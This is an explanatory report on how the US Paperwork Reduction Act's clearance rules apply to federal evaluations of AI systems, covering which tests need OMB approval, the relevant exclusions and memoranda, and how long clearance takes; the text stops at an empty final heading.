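# The Paperwork Reduction Act and government evaluation of AI

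## Why testing AI can require permission to ask questions

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a 1980 US law that governs how federal agencies collect information from the public. An agency must get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before asking the same questions of ten or more people or organisations outside the federal government. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews these requests. Most concern forms, such as tax returns and visa applications, but the rule also covers surveys and experiments, including some evaluations of artificial intelligence.

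Suppose an agency has built a chatbot to answer questions about a benefit such as food assistance, and its staff want to know whether ordinary applicants get correct answers and understand them. They plan to recruit 1,200 members of the public, have each one try the chatbot on a realistic problem, and then give everyone the same questionnaire. At half an hour each, this would take 600 hours of the public's time. Even though taking part is voluntary, the agency needs OMB's approval, usually called clearance, and must first invite public comment twice. The staff would not need clearance to run the chatbot through thousands of stored questions overnight. They could also question federal colleagues about it as part of those colleagues' work, which OIRA's *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act* lists among the common exemptions.

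### Kinds of AI evaluation

Whether the Act matters to an evaluation depends largely on who has to take part in it.

| Kind of evaluation | What happens | People outside government? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | A computer gives the system a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers | No |
| Red-teaming | People deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave | Sometimes; staff can do much of it |
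| User test | Observers watch people use the system to find out where it fails them | Yes, if the system serves the public |
| Field test | Ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions | Yes, as a rule |
| Survey | Many people answer the same questions about a system or their use of it | Yes, unless it covers only federal staff |
| Uplift study | Researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI | Usually |
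| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the AI tool, and researchers compare the results | Usually |

The categories overlap. An uplift study, for instance, is often also a randomised trial.

Benchmarks are the cheapest and most common of these methods, and their weaknesses are the main reason for wanting the others. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that a benchmark scores fixed outputs and so misses what happens when real people use a system. Developers may also have trained the model on the test questions, which inflates its score, and leading models now get near-perfect marks on many older tests, so the scores no longer separate them. A benchmark can show whether the benefits chatbot states the income limit correctly, but not whether an applicant who has never heard of the limit will think to ask about it, or will read the answer and wrongly conclude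 that there is no point in applying.

Some questions about dangerous uses of AI are of the same kind. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which access to a language model did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than access to the internet alone. The result applies to the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about those of 2026, but the comparison matters more because researchers need people working without AI as well as people working with it to learn what it adds.

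### Where the ten-person rule comes from

The rule grew out of complaints about government forms during the New Deal, long before agencies were evaluating AI. In *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025), a study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Mechanick recounts that President Franklin Roosevelt wrote in 1938 of his concern about the number of statistical reports agencies required from businesses. When the board that coordinated federal statistics asked for the public's views, Mechanick writes, it received many angry replies, particularly from small firms. The Federal Reports Act of 1942 gave the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, power to stop duplicate or unnecessary requests. It also barred agencies from collecting identical items from ten or more people, a threshold still in the law, until the Bureau had approved their plans or forms.

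Over the next three decades, critics accused the reviewers both of neglecting the job and of overdoing it. One dispute that bears on AI was over whether the review delayed federal investigations. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, two federal commissions failed to complete investigations of the oil and gas industries, and critics blamed OMB's review of their information requests. Congress responded by removing independent regulatory agencies from OMB's review. Yet the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two commissions, did not think the Federal Reports Act had slowed its investigations significantly, according to Mechanick.

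Complaints from constituents continued, and in 1974 Congress set up a Commission on Federal Paperwork. Its final report, in 1977, found that the existing controls suited statistical forms, but the great bulk of federal paperwork came from running programmes. It also found that several agencies shared the job of controlling paperwork. The commission made 770 recommendations, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a reference page from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. President Jimmy Carter signed the Paperwork Reduction Act on 11 December 1980. It replaced the 1942 law and created OIRA, partly because critics thought OMB had never assigned enough staff to the work.

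Congress rewrote the whole Act in 1995. The change that affected timing most was a new comment period. An agency must now publish its plan and take comments for 60 days before it submits anything to OMB, and a second comment period of at least 30 days follows the submission. The 1,200-person chatbot trial would go through both.

The Act aims to limit the burden on the public, meaning the time and money that people spend answering. It also aims to get as much practical use as possible out of the information that agencies collect, though critics of the Act mention this less. OIRA's guide presents the review partly as a check on whether the data will be accurate and fit for their purpose. In an AI evaluation, if the chatbot's designers recruited only people who already use the agency's website, or asked leading questions, 1,200 answers would be of little use, and a competent outside reviewer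 might notice the problem before the agency had spent the money.

### Who evaluates AI in the US government

Two groups do most of this work, for different reasons. A group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, studies AI models and how to measure them. The other group is made up of agencies that test the systems they buy, build or use.

NIST's specialist AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements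 with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models.

Much of the centre's published work covers tests that need no outside participants. It evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 later. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces that draft. But the centre's interests are widening, and NIST is now taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on a draft about how to evaluate uplift, which is hard to study without human participants. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation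 when agencies buy AI.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August 2026 draft of a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own purposes instead of relying on a standard test. An agency that used this method to test a public chatbot could well want to ask the public questions.

The second group is much larger. Ho and colleagues note that federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure, and classed over a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety. It is up to the agencies concerned, not NIST's centre, to determine whether these systems work for the people who depend on them.

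### What OMB requires of agencies that use AI

On 3 April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda that set the current rules. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is the main basis for decisions about applying for or continuing to receive critical benefits. A chatbot that screened applicants would very probably be high-impact, though one that only explained the rules might not be.

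For high-impact systems, agencies must among other things:

- test before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- keep monitoring afterwards for problems with performance, security and people's rights;
- give users and the public an option to send feedback, where appropriate, and use that feedback in decisions about the system.

An agency that cannot meet OMB's minimum practices for a high-impact system must stop using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt from these practices if that officer certifies them and people can, where possible, choose whether to take part. Pilots must still comply with other applicable law, so one that uses a standard questionnaire for the public can still need clearance. M-25-21 does not cover NIST's work on general methods for measuring AI, but the Act still applies to it.

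These duties require less contact with the public than they first appear to. An agency without access to a vendor's model may test it by sending it queries and observing the outputs, which involves no outsiders. It may also collect feedback through an open comment box, and OIRA's guide lists open-ended requests for comments as exempt from clearance. OMB recommends but does not require more ambitious methods, such as user tests and customer surveys. In a footnote to that recommendation, it encourages agencies to ask OMB whether these methods need clearance under the Act. An agency can therefore satisfy much of M-25-21 without submitting a questionnaire for review, and the Act is most burdensome for agencies that want to find out more than the minimum.

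The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies must make sure that their contracts let them test and assess what they buy, and should draw up plans with measurable outcomes for checking a vendor's performance. The two memoranda replaced guidance from the Biden administration, but the duty to test has so far remained. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* observed that the first memorandum kept much of the earlier guidance's substance.

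Both memoranda appear to still be in force in December 2026. A third, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added contract terms for purchases of large language models. The Department of Energy (2026) described it in a May letter as a follow-up to the first two. In August, the Office of Personnel Management was still using a category of AI that needs extra risk management, and it advised agencies that certain uses in hiring probably fall outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

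On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and earlier documents unchanged, and that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI. It therefore covers simple prediction software as well as the most advanced models. In December, the websites of major departments still used both terms, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" concerns the kind of experiment that researchers elsewhere call an AI uplift study.

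### The claim about delay, and other explanations

Mechanick, a critic of the Act, argues that its public comment periods seldom achieve much, cause enormous delays, and lead agencies to postpone or abandon collections that would have improved policy. This argument is about federal forms and surveys in general, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the chatbot trial with 1,200 participants, but the argument doesn't apply to an automated benchmark, because nobody outside government answers any questions.

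Mechanick also gives evidence for a different explanation, that agencies fail to use the freedom they already have. In 2016 OMB said that most user testing falls outside the Act, because watching people and talking with them informally differs from asking them a standard set of questions. Some agency officials kept insisting for years that user tests needed clearance, and in November 2024 OMB issued another memorandum to correct them. Mechanick partly blames agency lawyers, who tend to prefer an unnecessary procedure to the risk of a legal challenge. If this is also the main problem for AI evaluation, clearer advice and bolder lawyers might achieve much of what critics want Congress to do.

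Ho and colleagues argue instead that existing law already gives agencies the mandate and authority to evaluate AI properly, and that the central difficulties are independence and resources. Someone has to pay for evaluation, and the evaluators need some distance from the people who want the system to succeed. Suitable test data can also be hard to get. Buyers can also sign away the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that, despite having its own experts on AI governance, nearly bought a licence for an AI product on terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The restriction came from the contract, not the Paperwork Reduction Act, and was removed only after last-minute negotiations.

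These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns of testing. If clearance is the main obstacle, agencies should be running many benchmarks and staff-only tests while studies that need the public lag behind. If the main obstacle is caution, even user tests that OMB has declared exempt should be delayed. The clearest sign of a shortage of staff, money or data would be that even tests needing no permission are limited.

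## Which AI evaluations the Act covers

The rules on what needs clearance do not mention artificial intelligence, so officials have to apply a general test, written for forms and surveys, to chatbots and language models. Conclusions about particular kinds of AI evaluation are therefore inferences, and some are much more certain than others.

The test starts with the term "collection of information" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act. The term covers asking questions that meet the ten-person rule, having someone else obtain the answers, and imposing identical reporting or record-keeping requirements on ten or more persons. Most of the detail is in OMB's regulation, eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995).

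### Identical questions

The regulation treats interview guides, oral communications and automated techniques the same as paper questionnaires, so reading ten fixed questions aloud has the same legal effect as handing out a form. Letting people refuse to answer doesn't exempt the questions either, as with the 1,200-person chatbot trial.

An agency may not need clearance for conversations that differ from person to person. USDS's *User Research and the Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from a White House technology team, describes questions as non-standardised when they vary between people rather than following an identical list in every session. The guide presents seven government projects that needed no clearance. In one, the Department of Labor held ten unstructured one-to-one sessions with victims of unemployment fraud, then watched people read a draft website and asked them to think aloud.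 In another, a contractor held similar conversations for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The projects concerned ordinary websites and forms, but an agency could test the benefits chatbot in the same way.

Unscripted sessions help an agency find faults but are a poor way to measure how common those faults are. An agency might learn from a dozen conversations that applicants misread the chatbot's explanation of the income limit. To learn what share of applicants misread it, the agency has to ask more people the same thing, which usually makes the evaluation a collection under the Act.

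The Act can cover identical tasks as well as identical questions. OIRA's *Do I need clearance?* lists research studies and focus groups with "a set of the same questions or tasks" among the things that need clearance. An experiment in which 1,200 people all ask the chatbot whether the same imaginary family qualifies for food assistance would fit that description, even with no questionnaire at the end.

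### Ten persons in twelve months

The agency must count everyone it asks, not only those who answer, over any twelve-month period. If it puts the same questions to nine people in March and nine others in June, the count is eighteen. OIRA warns that an agency seeking nine respondents may still need clearance if more than ten people can respond, so closing an online questionnaire after nine replies may not avoid the requirement.

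Under the Act, "person" includes companies, associations, and state and local governments, and OIRA also applies it to foreign governments, businesses and individuals. A company normally counts as one person, however many employees help with its answer. If NIST's AI centre sent a developer a list of questions and forty engineers contributed to the reply, the developer would still count as one person.

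States deal with the applicants in programmes such as food assistance, so a federal agency that tests an AI tool on state caseworkers is testing it on people outside the federal government. If the agency addresses its questions to nine state departments and their caseworkers answer as part of their jobs, this probably counts as asking nine persons. If it asks thirty caseworkers for their own opinions, it would be safer to count thirty.

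The Act exempts questions to federal employees who answer as part of their work, unless the answers are for general statistical purposes. The eCFR text describes these as statistical compilations of general public interest, including ones about the status of federal programmes. A staff questionnaire meant to improve one department's AI assistant therefore seems safely exempt. A survey of staff in every department, for a published table on how the government uses AI, might well be covered.

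Agencies can easily miss that OIRA counts contractors as members of the public, because many contractors work beside federal staff and use the same software. A staff pilot could need clearance if ten of the people who receive its questionnaire are individual contractors. Retired and former federal employees also count as members of the public.

### Studies by contractors, grantees and companies

The Act still applies when an agency pays someone else to ask the questions. Under OMB's regulation, an agency sponsors a collection when it contracts for one or arranges one through a cooperative agreement, a type of funding in which the agency takes a substantial part in the work. If NIST hired a university to run an uplift study with 200 students, NIST would need clearance for the university's questions.

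A grantee's questions come under the Act only if the agency specifically requested the collection, or if the terms of the grant require the agency to approve the collection or its procedures. *Facilitating Scientific Research by Streamlining the Paperwork Reduction Act Process*, a 2010 memorandum by Sunstein, then head of OIRA, uses the National Science Foundation as an example. The foundation reviews proposals and pays for the research, but outside researchers choose the hypothesis and the method, so their surveys do not need clearance. An academic who won such a grant to study how people use chatbots would not need clearance for surveys either.

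Sunstein also explained that advice alone does not make an agency a sponsor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for instance, helps state and foreign governments design surveys that those governments run for themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could run an uplift study on its own initiative, take suggestions from NIST's scientists and give NIST the results, all without clearance. The study would need clearance if NIST had specifically asked for it or had the power to approve its design.

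The government is therefore freest to learn from studies over which it has little control. An independent academic may test a different model from the one an agency is about to buy, or publish after the agency has had to decide. A developer has a commercial interest in the result. To get a specific question about a system answered, the agency usually has to request the work, and that request triggers the Act.

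Some public bodies are outside the Act because they do not count as agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can survey people about the government's use of AI without OMB's approval. Government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do national defence research, do not count as agencies either. Such a laboratory could run its own study of AI and weapons without that approval, but if a federal department asked for the study, the department would probably be the sponsor.

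### Exclusions that matter for AI

OMB's regulation lists ten categories of material that it does not generally treat as "information". The most useful to AI evaluators is direct observation with unscripted conversation. Agency staff or contractors may do the observing, and there is no limit on the number of people. In *Flexibilities under the Paperwork Reduction Act for Compliance with Information Collection Requirements*, OIRA's administrator, Shelanski (2016), used this exclusion as the basis for OMB's advice on user tests and applied it to digital tools and their prototypes, which should include an unfinished chatbot.

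He also warned that many of the activities around an observation, such as recruitment, screening and debriefing, do come under the Act. If the agency sends 300 people a questionnaire to find twelve testers who differ in age, income and experience with computers, it may need clearance for the questionnaire even though it needs none for the test.

The exclusion for general requests for comment applies only if the agency publishes the request and considers comments without requiring commenters to give details about themselves beyond what identifies them. NIST could not, for example, use the exclusion to require everyone who comments on a draft guide to first answer questions about their company's AI systems.

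The exclusion for public meetings also covers webinars, forums and online chat sessions. An agency could demonstrate its chatbot to 500 people on a video call and discuss their reactions, but OIRA says the exclusion doesn't cover surveying the audience or asking everyone identical questions. Shelanski also listed certain contests and prize competitions as outside the Act. A public contest to make a chatbot misbehave might also fall outside the Act if entrants only submitted what they found, but giving them all a standard questionnaire would be much harder to defend.

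One exclusion covers questions put to patients during treatment or clinical research on a disorder. It could plausibly apply to questions for patients in a trial of an AI system that helps treat their disease. It is less likely to apply to a trial of a chatbot that books hospital appointments, since the chatbot does not prevent or treat a clinical disorder.

Congress excluded intelligence activities from the Act. The exclusion, in the U.S. Code's *Rules and regulations* pages, uses the definition in Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs the intelligence agencies. An evaluation therefore probably doesn't qualify just because it concerns national security. NIST is not an intelligence agency, so its centre could hardly rely on the exclusion for an experiment on AI and biological weapons. An intelligence agency that ran the same experiment as part of its authorised work would have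 a much stronger claim. Separate rules exclude criminal investigations and cases against specific companies, but those exclusions matter more to regulators than to evaluators.

### Whether an uplift study is an examination

Another of OMB's exclusions could, on a generous reading, cover much of an uplift study. It applies to "examinations designed to test the aptitude, abilities, or knowledge of the persons tested", along with information collected to identify or classify people in connection with those examinations. If NIST recruited 200 biology students, gave half of them access to a language model, and set them all the same scored tasks in planning laboratory work, the tasks would look very much like an examination.

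The argument for applying the exclusion is that each score records what a person could do under set conditions. The wording does not limit the exclusion to examinations for jobs, licences or school places. A student who sits a three-hour test for NIST also does not report facts about themselves or their business as a taxpayer does, and that was the sort of paperwork that worried Congress.

However, the researchers compare students' average scores with and without AI to learn about the AI rather than the students' ability, so it is doubtful that the examination is designed to test "the persons tested". OIRA's guidance also requires clearance for research studies that set the same tasks, and makes no exception for scored ones. Finally, the regulation allows OMB to decide that a specific item counts as information even when it falls within an excluded category.

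No published authority appears to settle the question. The objections seem stronger, and an agency would be unwise to rely on the exclusion without asking OIRA. Even if OIRA agreed that the exclusion applied, it might not cover the whole study. Researchers usually want to ask participants how they used the model, how confident they felt and whether they looked elsewhere for help, and these are identical questions of the kind the Act ordinarily covers. Questions about participants' training, asked beforehand to divide them into groups, are more likely to be excluded because the exclusion extends to classification.

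The exclusion fits a human baseline better. A human baseline measures how well people do a benchmark's tasks without AI, for comparison with a model's score. If NIST gave fifty cybersecurity professionals the same problems it gives a model, it would be trying to learn their abilities. The guidance about identical tasks would still leave some doubt about whether the exclusion applies.

### The 2024 memorandum on user tests

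OIRA's November 2024 memorandum, *Supporting Usability Testing Through Paperwork Reduction Act Flexibilities* (Revesz, 2024), was meant to correct over-cautious officials. It also allows agencies to go beyond unscripted conversation in user tests and ask any number of people structured, semi-structured or open-ended questions, if the purpose is to improve a form, website or service. Revesz relied on OMB's power to exclude "like items", meaning items similar to those already on its list of exclusions.

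According to Revesz, permitted questions include "What would you do next?", "What is your overall impression of this form?" and questions about someone's past experience of applying for federal benefits. A tester can also ask about what happens during the test, such as why a person looks frustrated. With small changes, all of these questions would suit a test of the benefits chatbot.

The memorandum still requires clearance when an agency:

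- gathers information to make causal inferences in a way that implies statistical rigour, including when it plans to publish descriptive statistics from the answers;
- uses the information to decide on someone's benefits;
- collects or keeps personally identifiable information, other than what it needs to contact the testers;
- asks questions related to developing surveys, measures of a programme's effectiveness or measures of outcomes.

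The Congressional Research Service's *Customer Experience Research, Usability Testing, and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2025) illustrates the limit on causal inference with an experiment on a government form. Researchers at the General Services Administration studied whether the position of the instructions affected how many people completed and submitted the form. The study would probably need clearance because its method resembled a randomised trial. An agency that randomly gave half its applicants an AI assistant and compared their success with that of the rest would be running a similar experiment.

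The memorandum therefore helps an agency fix its chatbot more than it helps the agency measure how well the chatbot works. Staff can watch fifty people use it, ask each the same prepared questions, rewrite the confusing answers and repeat the process. Showing that the new version cut the share of applicants who make mistakes from 20% to 10% would require them to measure an outcome and draw a causal conclusion.

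The memorandum is also an imperfect fit for AI because it never mentions AI and because a footnote ties the exclusion for questions to the purpose of reducing the burden of a form, website or service. A chatbot on an agency's website is very probably a service, and testing whether applicants get lost in it serves that purpose. Testing whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people with poor English is harder to describe as burden reduction, although Revesz also wrote more broadly of tests to "improve" a service. Testing whether a model helps people to plan an attack is not meant to improve a public service.

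The limit on personal information is awkward because people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. A tester who asks about their own claim may type in a name, an address and a medical condition, which the agency will then hold in its records. The agency can reduce this problem by giving testers an invented family to ask about. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since people may read an answer more carefully when their own money depends on it.

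The memorandum still appears to be in force. The original is now in the Biden White House archive, but in July 2026 OIRA's *Do I need clearance?* still linked to it and said that user tests need no clearance "in most circumstances". The memorandum gives agencies less security than a change to the statute would, because it is guidance and a later administration can withdraw it without going to Congress. Bain and Pahlka (2024), in *A win for good government and commonsense*, welcomed it for ending long-standing confusion but still wanted Congress to change the Act.

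### How the rules apply to common cases

The answers in this table are inferences about how the general rules apply to AI. An API (first row) is an interface that lets one computer program send requests to another.

| Evaluation | Clearance? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run through a vendor's API | No | The agency queries software and asks no person anything |
| Staff pilot of an AI assistant, with a questionnaire | Usually no | Federal employees answer as part of their work, and the agency does not want general statistics |
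| Twelve citizens try a chatbot while staff watch and talk with them | No | Direct observation with unscripted conversation is outside the Act |
| The same test with a fixed questionnaire | Depends on the purpose | The 2024 memorandum allows structured questions to improve the service, but not to measure its effectiveness |
| Thumbs-up button under each answer | Usually no | OIRA generally exempts simple ratings, unless they can serve policy or planning |
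| Analysis of existing usage logs | Usually no | The agency asks users no new questions |
| Red-teaming by paid staff of one contractor | Usually no | The firm counts once, and its staff are doing the agency's testing |
| Survey of 2,000 users | Yes | More than ten members of the public get identical questions |
| Uplift study with 200 volunteers, run under contract | Probably yes | The agency sponsors it, and the examination exclusion is doubtful |
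| Study of chatbot users by an academic who chose the topic, on a federal grant | No | The agency neither requested nor approves the questions |

The fixed questionnaire is the hardest case to classify. Revesz's list of exempt activities includes structured questions, but his definition of a user test mentions only semi-structured and open-ended ones. A tester who asks all twelve citizens the same five questions while they use the chatbot is probably exempt. Asking them to fill in a page of satisfaction scores afterwards looks more like a survey, and if the tester added up the scores for a public report, the memorandum's limits on the exemption would apply.

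The thumbs-up button raises a similar difficulty, because every user gets the same question and thousands may answer. OIRA says that agencies generally need no clearance to ask for a rating of a mobile app, unless they can use the results for policy or planning. It seems they could use the ratings to find and correct bad answers without clearance, but using them to decide whether to close a call centre and rely on the chatbot seems to be planning. Deciding whether to keep the chatbot running is a less clear case, and OMB tells agencies to use feedback in such decisions for high-impact systems. The case for clearance would be stronger if the agency also asked everyone to choose a reason for their rating from a menu.

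Usage logs are usually simpler because people typed their messages to get help, not to answer an evaluator's questions. But a chatbot that asks every applicant for their income and household size can itself conduct a collection of information, because it puts identical questions to the public and the regulation covers automated techniques. OIRA exempts online calculators, such as the one that helps taxpayers work out how much tax to withhold from their pay, as long as the agency does not use the answers for another purpose. A chatbot that estimates a person's benefit and then discards the figures resembles such a calculator, but an agency that stored the figures and later studied them to describe its applicants might lose the exemption. Privacy law can restrict the use of logs whether or not the Act applies.

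Whether the Act covers red-teaming depends on how the agency arranges it. If the agency deals with a security firm, the firm's thirty testers count as one respondent, and each tester will normally try different attacks and report different failures. If the agency recruited thirty independent specialists and gave them all the same tasks and form, the exercise would be close to an ordinary research study. Paying the specialists would not remove the need for clearance.

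Even a benchmark can come under the Act if the agency has others run it. An agency that asks ten or more developers for their models' scores on the same test is asking them an identical question, even though no member of the public uses the models. Fewer than ten developers can be enough if they make up most of an industry. An agency that already has access to the models can avoid this by running the benchmark itself.

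### What happens without clearance

The Act's main sanction, in the U.S. Code's *Public protection* provision, is that nobody can be penalised for ignoring a collection that lacks a valid OMB control number, which shows that the collection has clearance. The same applies if the agency fails to tell people that they need not respond to a collection without this number. They can raise this protection as a complete defence at any point, before the agency or in court.

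OMB's regulation extends the protection to people applying for benefits. If an agency makes applicants complete an uncleared form, it cannot turn them down merely for leaving the form blank, and it must let them prove in another reasonable way that they qualify. The protection does not cover duties that a statute itself imposes, such as filing a tax return.

This sanction has little practical effect on most AI evaluations, because a volunteer who quits a chatbot test faces no penalty and so needs no defence. It matters more when answers are compulsory, as they might be if a regulator sent the same demand to a dozen AI companies.

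The public protection provision imposes no fine on the agency or its staff, but skipping clearance has other consequences that are more serious for an evaluator. OIRA warns that it can expose an agency's work, including decisions based on the data, to legal challenge. OIRA may also insist that the collection stop, and OMB reports violations to Congress and the President. Anyone may ask OMB to determine whether they have to provide information to an agency, and OMB must normally respond within 60 days unless the request is frivolous. An agency that started the 1,200-person chatbot trial without clearance might therefore have to stop after 700 people had taken part. It would then have too few answers for its planned comparison, and a vendor that lost its contract because of those answers could use the missing clearance as an additional argument in court.

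## How clearance works and how long it takes

The two comment periods for the chatbot study add up to 90 days, but agencies commonly report that the whole process, from drafting the request to OMB's decision, takes six to nine months.

### Preparing the request

Staff who want the study draft its questions and take them to the agency's clearance officer, who coordinates requests under the Act and works with a desk officer at OIRA. The agency must review and certify the collection before OMB will consider it. Lawyers are closely involved because, according to Mechanick, general counsels are usually in charge of compliance with the Act.

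The main document is the supporting statement. Part A has 18 questions, including why the agency needs the information and whether it is available elsewhere. Studies that use statistical methods also need Part B, which brings the total to 23 questions, according to the ACUS report *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies* (Shapiro, 2018). The chatbot study would need Part B because the agency wants to estimate what share of all applicants would understand the answers.

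OMB's regulation, eCFR's *General requirements*, requires an agency requesting clearance to show that it has taken every reasonable step to make the collection useful, avoid duplication and impose no more burden than necessary. OMB will also refuse a statistical survey whose results cannot be generalised to the group being studied, unless the agency proves a substantial need. A sample of only the agency's website visitors would probably fail this test. The agency may also face questions about its choice of control group, since OIRA gives revising a control group as an example of how to make a collection more useful.

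Two smaller requirements are likely to affect AI studies. The agency must explain any payment it makes to participants, and it normally cannot promise them confidentiality unless it has the legal authority and data security to support that promise. It would have to settle whether it has both before telling testers what will happen to their conversations with the chatbot.

The finished package includes the questionnaire, any instructions for interviewers and the material that participants will read. The agency does not need all of this for the first public notice, which mainly describes the information to be collected, the respondents, the purpose and the expected burden. OIRA therefore advises agencies to open the first comment period while they are still preparing the package.

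### Counting the burden

Agencies usually calculate burden in hours a year:

annual burden = respondents × responses per respondent per year × hours per response

If the agency shortens its chatbot sessions from half an hour to 20 minutes, the burden falls from 600 hours to 400 (1,200 × 1 × ⅓).

The 20 minutes must include the time people spend reading instructions, searching for information and checking their answers, as well as answering the questionnaire. All of this counts under the statutory definition of burden, which OMB (2023) quotes in a report on federal paperwork. If the agency also sends a two-minute screening form to 3,000 people to find its 1,200 participants, it has to add 100 hours to its estimate.

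The burden of a chatbot conversation is harder to estimate than that of a form because conversations have no fixed length. If sessions turned out to average 50 minutes, the burden would be 1,000 hours. OMB can reopen an approved collection when the agency's original estimate was materially wrong. The agency could reduce this risk by first timing sessions with a few federal employees, or with up to nine outsiders.

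Counting hours also leaves out some of the burden on participants. OMB has asked agencies to consider stress and the effort of learning how a programme works, but Mechanick finds that agencies still focus overwhelmingly on hours. Twenty minutes of rehearsing a claim for food assistance may be harder on someone who was recently refused it than on someone who has never needed it.

On the ordinary route, the two comment periods are the same length regardless of burden. A study that takes 400 hours of the public's time has the same periods as a form that takes 4 million hours, unless the study qualifies for a quicker route, such as generic clearance.

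### From the first notice to a control number

The agency publishes its first notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It asks whether the collection is necessary, whether the burden estimate is right and how to improve the information. Agencies still allow the full 60 days. For example, ATF, the federal firearms bureau, opened comment periods on 16 October 2026 that run until 15 December.

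The agency must then consider the comments, make any changes and summarise its responses for OMB. The law sets no minimum time for this step, and most agencies have little to answer because few notices attract comments.

Next, the agency submits the package and publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment to OMB. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* requires OMB to allow those 30 days before it decides. OMB has 60 days to decide, counted from its receipt of the request or the notice's publication, whichever is later. The 30-day comment period is included in those 60 days. A request that arrives after noon counts as received on the next business day.

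OMB may approve the collection, reject it or tell the agency to change it. An independent commission with several members, such as the Federal Trade Commission, can vote by majority to overrule a rejection. NIST and the departments that run benefit programmes have no such power.

If OMB misses its deadline, the agency can request a control number. Under eCFR's *Clearance of collections of information, other than those contained in proposed rules*, OMB must then assign one without further delay, valid for up to a year. That would be long enough for the chatbot study. Even so, OIRA tells agencies that reviews can sometimes take longer than 60 days. An agency may hesitate to demand a number when the same desk officer will review its next request, though nobody appears to have counted how often agencies do so.

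Ordinary approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency has to seek comments again, explain how it has used the information so far, and submit its request at least 60 days before the approval expires. The agency can keep collecting information while OMB considers the renewal.

### Two calendars for the chatbot study

The first calendar below includes only the waiting time the law requires. The second illustrates how the same request could take about nine months.

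| Stage | Legal minimum | About nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and internal review | No set time | 70 days |
| Getting the first notice published | No set time | 5 days |
| First comment period | 60 days | 60 days |
| Answering comments, finishing the package and further internal review | No set time | 70 days |
| Getting the second notice published | No set time | 5 days |
| Second comment period and OMB's review | 30 days | 60 days |
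| Total | 90 days | 270 days |

If work began on 1 February 2027, the agency could start the study in early May on the first calendar and in late October on the second. Published estimates give only totals, so the two 70-day entries divide the time left after the comment periods, OMB's review and publication.

No agency could finish in 90 days, because it also needs time to write the request. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes 90 days as a minimum that doesn't include internal work. Publishing each notice generally takes three business days, and OMB may use all of its 60 days. Mechanick estimates that getting through both comment periods takes four or five months, which is a more realistic target for an agency that works quickly.

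The law requires only 90 of the 270 days in the nine-month calendar. OMB's other 30 days are optional. The agency accounts for 140 days, and bureaucratic habit explains at most part of them. A sound questionnaire and sampling plan would take weeks to prepare even without the Act, and the agency must by law consider comments.

Mechanick argues that unnecessary layers of internal review often delay collections more than public comment does. But a timetable from the Office of Information Resources Management at the Department of Health and Human Services, archived in 2004, allowed only two days for headquarters approval after the first comment period and one day to send the package to OMB.

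Mechanick also thinks the law encourages agencies' slow habits. An agency that streamlines its own review still has to wait four or five months, so it gains less than it would if the law allowed approval in one or two. If this is right, shortening the comment periods would save more than the days Congress removed, because agencies would also speed up their own reviews. This is plausible but untested, and agencies already have a good reason to streamline, since doing so could cut the process from nine months to five.

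### Estimates and missing measurements

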